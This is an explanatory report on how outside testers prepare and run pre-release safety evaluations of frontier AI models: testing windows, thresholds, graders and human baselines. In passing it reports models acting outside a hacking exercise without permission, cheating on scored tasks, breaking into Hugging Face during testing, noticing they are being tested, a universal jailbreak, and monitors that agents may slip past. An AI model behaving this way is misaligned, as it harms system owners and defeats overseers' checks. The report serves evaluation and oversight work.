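# Preparing AI safety evaluations before the model is available

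## How new AI models are tested before release and how long testers get

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, or tends to do, together with the rules for scoring it. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these evaluations before a major release and usually let some outside organisations run their own. Testers want to learn, while there is still time to add safeguards, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives or sabotages the people it works for. Outside testers often get the new model for a few days or weeks, but a good test can take months to build, so what they can test depends heavily on how much of the work they finish beforehand.

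### Who tests, and for what

The developer does most of the testing. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its staff measured how well the model could hack, help with biological and chemical weapons, and speed up AI research. They also checked how easily users could talk it out of refusing requests and how often it overstepped its instructions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the results. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards.

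Outside groups ran narrower tests on the same model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the model's knowledge of biology and its performance on laboratory design tasks. Irregular, a security company, set it hacking challenges. Apollo Research, which specialises in models that scheme against their developers, looked for deception and sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, studied whether the model would attack targets without permission and whether it could hide its reasoning. Two other groups appear repeatedly in the record: METR, a nonprofit known for measuring how long a software task an AI agent can complete by itself, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

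Besides tests run by outsiders, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists reviews of the company's methods and sessions in which experts try the model on problems from their own field. OpenAI ran an expensive experiment in which it retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. It then asked outsiders to criticise the method and results, because few of them had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment.

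The testers work on the developer's terms. OpenAI has them sign non-disclosure agreements, reviews what they publish, and offers all of them payment that does not depend on the result. METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free access and computing credits. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that the company's review had not changed its conclusions. It added that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that rested on non-public information, so the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

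An evaluation can be as simple as an exam. One of SecureBio's has 322 questions about virology experiments that went wrong, and a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Other evaluations need a test environment, which is a simulated computer system or workspace where an AI agent attempts a multi-step task. UK AISI placed Astra in a mock hacking exercise where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

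A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol in one called ReAct. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings, and sometimes training the model further, so that a test measures the most the model can do. For example, OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents when they had it attack a well-protected web browser. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training, such as the near-final version of Astra that Apollo received. The testing window is the time between an evaluator's first access to a new model and the due date for results. Apollo's testing period for Astra lasted three days.

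### What a release decision takes from the results

Developers compare scores with thresholds. OpenAI has two thresholds for each area of severe risk, High and Critical. In biology, High means that the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company uses four tests as indicators. It set the bar on the virology questions at 31 percent, roughly the 80th percentile among the virologists SecureBio recruited, and Astra scored 56 percent. On a second test, about laboratory knowledge that rarely appears in print, Astra scored 63 percent against a bar of 80, but it had refused a large share of the questions. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90 percent. Astra was over the bar on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High.

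OpenAI rated Astra Critical in hacking, its first model at that level. The rating led to stricter safeguards, including some for use inside the company. After an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch.

Test results often determine which protections a model ships with and who may use it. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a large jump in capability and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the previous version's biological safeguards and cited METR's testing as consistent with its own finding that the model posed little risk of automating AI research. Developers typically use outside results this way, to check a judgement they have already formed.

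The check can be weaker than it looks. METR's main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated, and METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

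No outside tester in these cases could veto a release, so when a tester runs out of time, the developer launches with less evidence. In April 2026, after six hours of expert effort, UK AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked for many different requests (a universal jailbreak). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute could not properly test whether the final configuration worked.

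### How long testers have had

Nobody keeps an official register of testing windows, so the public record consists of what developers and testers chose to disclose. Many releases had outside tests whose length was not disclosed. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen gathered the figures disclosed up to April 2026, using an AI model to find the passages and checking some by hand. For GPT-5, METR's own report gives the same date of first access as miclchen. The latest case comes from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relays Financial Times reporting.

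| Model and release | Tester | First access or start | Time for testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Outside experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before release | Not stated | miclchen |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 9 days before release | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | Not stated | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
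| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 4 weeks before release | 3 weeks | METR, miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | 7 days before release | Under a week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 11 days before release | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | Not stated | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days | miclchen |
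| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | Not stated | 3 days | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (reported September 2026) | UK AISI | None before release | None | Ticong |

Testers can have less time to work than the period between first access and release suggests. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the model's release on 7 August, but it delivered preliminary results on 1 August, which left three weeks for the work. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch, but has since indicated that its real window was shorter, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

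How much testers can do in a day also depends on how many runs their access allows. Apollo had high-throughput access to Astra on two of its three days and completed 10,000 runs of a single sabotage test and another 20,000 control runs, but the results were hard to interpret. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in about half of the samples, and such awareness may make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. UK AISI, which also tested Astra, did not complete the multi-step tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

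It is harder to tell from these figures whether testing windows are shrinking. METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024, so short windows are not new, and the longest well-documented window falls in the middle of the period. The fairest comparison would be between METR's own windows over time, but its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol does not give the length of its access. The windows disclosed for 2026 are all eight days or fewer, but they come from a handful of releases and from testers doing quite different jobs.

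### Twenty business days in Europe, up to thirty days in America

The European Union has the clearest benchmark for pre-release testing. Its *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (EU AI Office, July 2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to evaluating the most powerful models, deciding whether to go ahead based on the risks they find, and reporting to the AI Office before they put a model on the market. Appendix 3.4, as quoted by miclchen, gives 20 business days or more as the appropriate period for most risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, gives the same figure but calls it "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

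Twenty business days is four calendar weeks. METR's access to GPT-5 just reached four weeks, but its work lasted only three. Every later window in the table is shorter than two weeks. The Code's wording leaves room for exceptions, so a short window does not by itself show a breach. A minor update also needs less study than a new generation of model, but GPT-6 Astra was not a minor update.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that extra time lets evaluators design methods for the particular model, fix faulty tests and run them again. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous capability or report one that isn't there. But the developer must assign staff to oversee the evaluators and may have to move a release date. Charnock and colleagues think practices from other industries, such as appointing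 one person to coordinate the evaluation, can keep the burden on staff manageable. These practices do little to prevent a delayed release, which is probably the drawback that companies competing to ship first care about most.

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, US government agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking capability. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to "trusted partners", selected organisations that receive a model early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting one official both set the standard and apply it, and for naming no public criteria for the partners.

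The order's thirty days may not give testers longer than the European norm, because thirty days is the maximum and the European twenty business days is a minimum. The thirty days are also counted back from the release to partners, which may come before the public launch. The order gives this access to government agencies, so it doesn't lengthen the window for a group like METR or SecureBio. How the agencies use the time is unknown. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in early August that the White House had completed the voluntary framework for the tests by its deadline. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it.

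### What testers say about their access

In July 2026, some testers told reporters that they were getting far less time to test models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also complained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, under a cap on requests. They hit the cap quickly and cannot run large evaluations before the launch, so a week of access may allow much less than a week of testing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed both problems to companies granting access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side".

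Anthropic gave UK AISI no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested its predecessor and earlier systems at several stages of development. But that same September, the leading companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the commitment but warns that it may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

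Apollo Research argues for such embedding because harm can begin long before launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem. Evaluators inside a company would see early versions sooner, but they would still have to wait for the final one, and the developer would still decide how much time to leave between that version and its release. Testers can control how much work they leave for that period, which depends on which steps of an assessment have to wait for the model.

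## Which steps of an assessment need the model and which do not

### Critical paths and slack

Moving a step out of the testing window shortens the window only if that step was delaying the result. The critical path method identifies such steps. DuPont and Remington Rand developed it in the late 1950s to schedule construction projects by computer. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes how planners first list a project's jobs and note which ones have to wait for which others, then add durations. The critical path is the chain of dependent jobs with the longest total duration, and it sets the shortest time in which the project can finish.

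A delay to any job on the critical path delays the project by the same amount. The other jobs have slack, which is how long each can slip without delaying the project. A job's slack is the latest time it can finish without delaying the project, minus its earliest start time and its duration.

Suppose an evaluator needs four weeks to write a set of biology questions. A colleague then spends three weeks collecting experts' answers, while an engineer spends one week building an automatic grader. When both have finished, the team takes one more week to score the experts and set a pass mark. The longest chain runs through the questions, the experts' answers and the pass mark, and takes eight weeks. The engineer can build the grader at any time in weeks five to seven, so that job has two weeks of slack, and finishing it faster would not make the test ready sooner. Collecting the answers one or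 two weeks faster would bring the finish forward by the same amount. After that, the chain through the grader is just as long, and the team has to speed up both jobs, or a step they share, to save more time.

Kelley and Walker also treated deliveries as jobs, because work may have to wait for materials, drawings or money. In their first full test, on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, the new method identified seven critical deliveries, three of which were missing from the list DuPont's usual schedulers had already made.

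An evaluator can't make a new model arrive sooner, and the steps that need the model can't begin until it does. The evaluator can keep any other step from delaying the assessment by starting it early enough, though the time saved depends on how long the steps take.

### A test for each step

A step needs the model if the evaluator could not finish it, to the standard the decision needs, before the model exists. Evaluators can start almost any step before then, so the test is whether they can finish it. For example, they can list prompts to try on a new model months ahead, but they can't know which prompt works best until they test them on it.

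The scores a new model should be compared with depend on the decision. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes a quick assessment that checks only whether a new model is weaker than one already judged safe. The older model's scores are enough for that, but a developer that wants to know whether a model can substitute for a virologist needs scores from virologists.

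If a step needs a model, evaluators can check whether another capable model would do. Many steps need a model to practise on but don't need the new one. These steps still count as model-independent work, meaning work that evaluators can finish without access to the model under review. Model-dependent work is work they cannot start, or cannot finish, without that model.

| Step | What it needs | What could bring it back into the testing window |
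|---|---|---|
| Describing how harm could come about | No model | The new model has an ability nobody planned for |
| Writing questions and building test environments | No model | The tasks turn out too easy or too hard |
| Measuring people on the same tasks | No model | The tasks change, or people's other tools improve |
| Setting thresholds | No model | The model passes the highest one |
| Debugging tasks | A capable model | A stronger model exposes new faults |
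| Calibrating automatic graders | A capable model | The model gives correct answers of an unexpected kind |
| Rehearsing the whole pipeline | A capable model | The developer grants a different kind of access |
| Choosing final prompts, tools and settings | This model | Already there |
| Running the tests and interpreting the results | This model | Already there |
| Testing the final safeguards | This model and its finished safeguards | Already there |

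Much of the intellectual work does not need the model. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) divides the evaluation of an existing model into four steps: evaluators work out how the system could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, try to get the model to do those tasks, and act on the result. Evaluators could do the first two steps before the model is trained.

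A practice model is useful for developing automatic graders. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes using language models to grade open-ended answers against rubrics written by experts. The institute's staff revise the grader's instructions in rounds and check its marks against those of human experts. The answers used for this can come from older models. The institute periodically runs its automated tests on publicly available systems to get scores for comparison. These runs can also reveal broken tools or tasks that no agent can complete.

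Staff at the institute document, review and approve their experiments and draft the report before connecting a new model. They choose the final prompts, setup and model settings only after they have access. This division is close to the one that results from applying the test above.

### Where the EU Code draws the line

The Code of Practice published by the EU AI Office has a similar-sounding division. Under Measure 3.1, companies gather "model-independent information", which the glossary defines as information "not tied to a specific model" that can inform risk assessment across several models. Suggested methods include literature reviews, expert interviews, incident databases, forecasts of general trends and studies of other models on the market. Measure 3.2 covers the evaluations themselves, including open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

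Measure 3.2 of the Code covers both designing and running evaluations. The design should draw on what the company learned under Measure 3.1, and the methods should suit the model. The 20 business days in Appendix 3.4 include time to "design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests. By the test above, most of the design and much of the debugging could happen before that period begins. An evaluator who arrives with working tests could spend nearly all 20 days running them and studying the results.

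There is a mismatch in the other direction too. One of the methods under Measure 3.1 is a review of training data, for example for signs of tampering. If the data belong to the model being assessed, nobody can finish the review until the developer has settled what goes into the training. The review is therefore hardly independent of the model, even though it may not need the finished version.

The two lines differ because the Code sorts a company's duties by the kind of evidence they produce and isn't meant as a schedule. It doesn't stop anyone from designing tests early. But a planner who read "model-independent" in the Code as "everything we can do in advance" would leave out the questions, test environments and human baselines, which are some of the slowest things to produce.

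Neither of those measures covers risk scenarios or thresholds. Companies develop scenarios under Measure 2.2 and define measurable risk tiers under Measure 4.1. They have to confirm the framework containing those tiers at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Each risk with tiers must have at least one that the model has not reached. A company can write its tiers long before it trains the model, but it has to add a higher one if the model reaches the top tier.

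### A rubric meets an answer nobody foresaw

A grader that works well on older models may fail on a better one. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' own code and data. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78 percent under automatic grading and 95 percent after the benchmark's team checked its answers by hand. The team found eight tasks on which the grader had wrongly rejected the model's answers, and dropped a ninth because a dataset was no longer online. In some cases the model had used a valid method the team hadn't anticipated, and in others the accepted range was so narrow that a tiny numerical difference counted as a mistake.

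Rehearsing on the models available when the team built the benchmark would probably not have caught most of the faults. The best agents then scored about 20 percent, so few of them got far enough to expose the faults. Calibrating a grader may therefore require a model about as capable as the one under review, and for a frontier model, no such model may exist until the frontier model itself arrives.

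CORE-Bench doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but in a safety test the same errors would make a model look less capable than it is. With a threshold anywhere between 78 and 95 percent, the automatic score would have wrongly placed the model below it. The team needed three days to validate the new results, as long as Apollo Research's whole testing period for GPT-6 Astra.

Testing in the team's standard scaffold also understated what Opus 4.5 could do. The model scored 42 percent there and 78 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The earlier Opus 4.1 had done better in the standard scaffold, with 51 percent against 42 in Claude Code, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. An evaluator who had chosen a scaffold in advance based on Opus 4.1's scores would have chosen the standard one, and Opus 4.5 would have scored little more than half of what it achieved in Claude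 Code. Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to its own scaffold, or that the detailed instructions in the standard one may hinder stronger models, but says the team is unsure.

### A control group grows old

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. The control group works without the model, so an evaluator could in principle recruit them, train them and record their results months before the model exists.

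The study compares people who have the model with people who don't, and the comparison means little if the groups differ in other ways. Researchers normally guard against this by assigning people to the groups at random and running both at once. If they run the control group early, they lose that protection. The later participants may have more practice with AI tools, or the instructors may have got better at explaining the task. The control group also usually has internet search, which changes over time.

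Suppose 20 percent of a control group completed a task last year, and 35 percent of people with the new model complete it now. The apparent uplift is 15 percentage points. But if search has improved so much that 30 percent of a new control group would succeed today, the model adds only 5 points. Using the old control group can also make the uplift look too small, for instance if that group happened to include more people with laboratory experience.

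An evaluator could run a small fresh control group alongside the people who use the model and compare it with the earlier control group. Part of the work would then have to happen while the model is available, and a small group will only reveal a large shift. The Frontier Model Forum makes a more radical suggestion: run uplift studies periodically to assess the general level of risk, and apply the findings to representative models. Both groups can then take part at the same time and without a deadline. However, such a study doesn't directly measure the new model's effect, which could be a serious gap if the new model is much better than the one in the study.

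### Guessing how hard to make the tasks

Anyone who writes tasks for a model that doesn't exist yet has to guess what it will be able to do. If the tasks are too hard, the model scores zero and evaluators can't tell how close it came. The AI Security Institute recommends giving partial credit or breaking a hard task into milestones, so that even a failed attempt provides some information. This makes it less of a problem if the tasks turn out too hard, but it doesn't help if the model completes all of them.

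In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded the threshold on one of Anthropic's tests, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The threshold was a 100-fold speedup, and the model reached 427-fold with one experimental scaffold. It also passed a 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. According to the commentary, Anthropic then judged the model's autonomy mainly from impressions and an internal survey of 16 people. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz complained that capabilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal tests.

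People can't answer a survey about a model until they have used it. Because Anthropic relied on a survey, it needed the model to answer a question that a threshold written in advance should have settled. The survey was also weaker evidence than what Anthropic had planned to use.

### Testing safeguards that are not finished

A safeguard test can be delayed even after the evaluator has the model, because the developer may still be changing the filters and refusal training that will protect it at launch. With GPT-5.5, for example, UK AISI had the model but couldn't properly test the final safeguards. A plan based only on when the model arrives would miss this delay.

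Before the model is available, evaluators can collect harmful requests, write attacks, decide what counts as a successful one, and practise on the safeguards of an earlier model. How much more they can do depends on where the safeguard sits. A filter that screens users' requests is separate software, so if the developer finishes it early, evaluators can attack it before the model is ready. Training a model to refuse changes the model itself, so evaluators need that model to test the result. Evaluators can partly test a filter on the model's answers by feeding it answers from another model, but the new model may phrase things differently.

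The developer can also tell evaluators which safeguards it intends to use, as the AI Security Institute asks companies to do. That helps with planning, but a test of the intended safeguards doesn't show that the finished ones work. The EU AI Office's Code asks companies to consider whether their safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. An evaluator can start thinking about these questions early, but a launch decision requires someone to attack the version that will ship.

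### When a forecast fails

Assessment steps depend on the model to different degrees. Most of CORE-Bench's automatic grading still worked for Opus 4.5, and the team had to repair only the part where the new model exposed flaws. The more a new model differs from what evaluators expected, the more of a prepared step they have to redo. Even the risk scenarios may need revision. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model with a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may require new threat modelling with experts, even if it scores worse than its predecessors on the usual benchmarks.

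Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can make the necessary forecasts well. They argue that evaluators can warn of dangers in future models only if they have thought of every relevant route to harm. The lesser abilities they test for must also appear before the dangerous ones, early enough to leave time to act. Finally, evaluators must be able to predict capabilities accurately, and in 2024 nobody had a track record of doing so. They conclude that development should stop if companies cannot justify these assumptions.

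Preparing a test in advance requires less foresight than that, because the evaluator will eventually run the test on the real model and can then find out whether the forecast was right. An evaluator who notices a bad forecast loses time, but an unnoticed mistake, such as a grader that rejects correct answers, can make a dangerous model look safe. Evaluators therefore need to keep some of the testing window free for reading the model's answers.

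DuPont's Louisville plant had a similar problem. It made a self-detonating chemical, so maintenance had to wait for a shutdown, and staff doubted they could plan the work before opening the reactor and looking inside. Kelley and Walker found that most jobs were the same every time. The planners prepared a library of schedules, usually fewer than a dozen, picked the closest match before each shutdown, and switched to another if too much unexpected work came up. Smaller surprises fitted into the slack, because only about a tenth of the jobs were critical. The average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93.

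Evaluators can build their own library by preparing tasks at several levels of difficulty and more than one scaffold. Spare time is harder to get, since in a three-day window any time a tester spends repairing a grader leaves less for running the tests.

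## Writing questions, building test environments and measuring human performance in advance

People do most of the work of building a library of tests. Experts write questions, engineers build test environments, and others attempt the same tasks so that evaluators can compare a model's score with human performance. All of this can happen before the new model arrives, but evaluators can't usefully time people on a task until its author has finished changing it.

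### Questions from specialists

The UK's AI Security Institute relies more on open questions than on multiple choice, and the answers are typically 100 to 400 words long. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that open questions are closer to how people use chatbots, and that a model can't answer them by ruling out wrong options. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test gives options, but its all-or-nothing marking makes elimination less useful. A simple program can mark that test, while open answers need a marking guide and either an expert or a language model to read them.

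The institute's writers start by considering who might ask the question. A novice's question may contain a common misconception, while a trained scientist's may combine fields that few novices would connect. Writers often make the mistake of writing exam questions, which are a poor guide to whether a model would help a real person do harm. They avoid questions that a quick web search would answer, so that the test measures more than memory. AISI (2024), published under the institute's earlier name, reported testing five models on more than 600 private, expert-written questions about chemistry and biology.

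Each question comes with a guide to what makes an answer correct, partly correct or wrong, and small mismatches between question and guide cause errors. If the guide requires two of five possible items, the question has to ask for two. If a question asks for the name of the prime minister and the guide also mentions when that person took office, an automatic grader may take marks off a correct answer for leaving out the date. To catch such problems, the institute has people or existing AI systems answer the draft questions, then revises the questions and guides together. This usually takes two or three rounds, so a set of 600 questions would produce 1,200 to 1,800 answers to read, even with only one answer per question in each round.

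Staff check the automatic grader against experts, typically people with PhDs in the subject, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement. Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement between the graders and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike a percentage of matching marks, alpha can treat confusing "correct" with "wrong" as a larger error than confusing "correct" with "partly correct". The institute's finished question sets usually reach 0.75 to 0.90, which means the graders disagree between a tenth and a quarter as much as they would by chance. Better instructions to the automatic grader raised agreement the most. Having it mark each answer five times and taking the most common grade helped less, and marking more than ten times added very little.

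Checking the grader on the new model's answers has to wait until the model is available. For each question set, the institute typically has experts mark 50 of these answers and compares the grader's marks with theirs. An evaluator with six question sets would need experts to mark 300 answers during the testing window, so it would help to book them beforehand.

### Building an environment

A common way to make a hard test is to find problems that fewer and fewer people can solve. GPQA, a set of science questions at roughly PhD level, follows this approach. David Rein, who worked on both GPQA and METR's tasks, said in *47*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), that it misses a lot of what people can do and AI systems can't. METR therefore tried to factor out rare expertise and measure how long a task a model can complete.

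METR built two main collections of test tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST has 189 tasks in 78 families, drawn from machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Each HCAST task consists of written instructions, starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. RE-Bench has seven machine learning research problems, each of which should take an expert about eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used RE-Bench, 97 of the HCAST tasks and a separate set of 66 very short tasks.

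Writing a task's specification is a separate job from implementing it. When METR offered outsiders a bounty for tasks, it asked separately for ideas, detailed specifications and well-tested implementations. It wanted tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, ideally including some that would take more than 20 hours. The tasks also had to be free of bugs and loopholes that would make a success or failure misleading.

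Scoring is harder to build for some tasks than for others. For hacking tests, the AI Security Institute often hides a "flag" in the target computer system, and the scoring program only has to check whether the agent found it. RE-Bench needs finer scores. One of its environments contains a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, are in the wrong order, and the agent has to repair the model as fully as it can. The score is log(loss − 1.5), where the loss measures how badly the repaired model predicts text. Lower is better, and each halving of the distance to 1.5 improves the score by the same amount, so an evaluator can tell a partial repair from no repair.

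Agents that look for shortcuts make scoring harder. An agent may search for a published solution, or look through the later history of a code repository and copy the fix. For an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build environments. One founder said that making the scoring robust takes "many many iterations". Even then, some loopholes remain. One RE-Bench task forbids certain functions, and models have sometimes used them indirectly in ways that the scoring program can't detect, though Kwa and colleagues found that this made no meaningful difference to their results.

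Scoring can also be too generous when nobody cheats. Software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. This matters a great deal when testing whether models can take over research, but less when testing hacking, because a break-in that works is dangerous even if the code is untidy.

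Evaluators have to keep the tasks secret and the agent contained. METR withholds most HCAST tasks so that developers don't train on them, accidentally or deliberately. Containment has become more urgent since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter isolation and monitoring help, but that it is hard for people to build a secure box for something much smarter than they are. In September 2026, METR staff described a monitor that checks each action an agent takes and can block it, and they identified gaps in the evidence that it works. Evaluators can build and rehearse using such a monitor with existing models, but a more capable model may still find a way past it.

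Tests for deception or sabotage also have to look real, which may be the hardest part to prepare. In November 2026, researchers writing in METR's *Notes* had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions highly realistic simulations as one possible solution, but METR doesn't yet know whether it can build them.

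Finally, someone has to show that each task is possible. Kwa and colleagues had at least one person complete each task. Many of these people were METR staff, and their times did not count towards the human baselines.

### What the building costs

Rein told Filan that creating the tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of METR's work, ahead of paying people to attempt them. The figures below come from different kinds of project. *AgentSynth* (2025), a paper on generating tasks automatically, compares the labour that went into older, hand-built task sets. Barber and Denain's prices are mostly for environments that AI companies buy to train models, although the firms selling them also get some orders for tests.

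| What an evaluator might build or buy | Labour or price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One OSWorld task (operating a computer, at most 15 steps) | About 4.4 hours | *AgentSynth* |
| One TheAgentCompany task (office work in a simulated firm) | About 17 hours | *AgentSynth* |
| One typical training task | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One unusually complex software task | $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
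| A replica of a website | About $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A good replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One serious unpublished software vulnerability | $50,000 to $100,000 | Axios |

The 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany took 3,000 hours of work, or 75 working weeks for one person. Ten people could in theory finish in under eight weeks, though in practice the checking is hard to divide among them. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A safety evaluator would also usually need exclusive tasks, because a task that developers have already trained on is of little use as a test. Two founders put the price of an exclusive sale at four to five times that of a shared one.

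The last row of the table comes from a project that may never happen. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that his company had received a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities on the exploit market, where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. Twenty vulnerabilities would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of building test environments around them.

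Buying a flaw early is risky because the software's maker may fix it, or someone else may publish it, before the new model arrives. The evaluator could also report the flaw to protect the software's users, but that would probably spoil the test too. An evaluator can therefore do this preparation in advance but may have to repeat it. One AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could simply look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but the evaluator would have no known flaws to score against, and the model would be probing other people's systems.

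### Timing people on the same tasks

Human baselines are the clearest case of work that an evaluator can finish before the model is available, because a new model doesn't change how long an engineer takes to find a particular bug. Questions and test environments are harder to finish early. Question writers have to guess how good the next model will be, and engineers need a capable model to debug an environment.

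METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. For HCAST, they worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, with the same instructions. They could use the web but not AI assistants, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. It paid bonuses for completing tasks and for working faster than others. For RE-Bench, participants had eight hours to get the best score they could. They could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than they would have been without AI.

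Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 human baseline attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. One person would need 63 working weeks to do this, and twenty people would need a little over three, if an evaluator could find that many with the right skills who were free at the same time. One of the paper's authors said the baselines cost over $150,000, in a reply to the post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. That figure excludes the bounty for new tasks and the software for running the attempts.

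Smaller projects sometimes skip measuring human performance. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 110 web research tasks but has no controlled human baseline. The paper estimates that paying one person to attempt every task would cost $4,950, at three hours per task and $15 an hour.

Evaluators must choose how to combine several people's times into one number. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of office work, researchers screened 20 people with an interview and sample tasks, then averaged the two shortest valid times for each task. If three people succeeded in 2, 4 and 8 hours, METR's method would give 4 hours and the office test's method would give 3. A threshold in hours is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states how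 the times were averaged.

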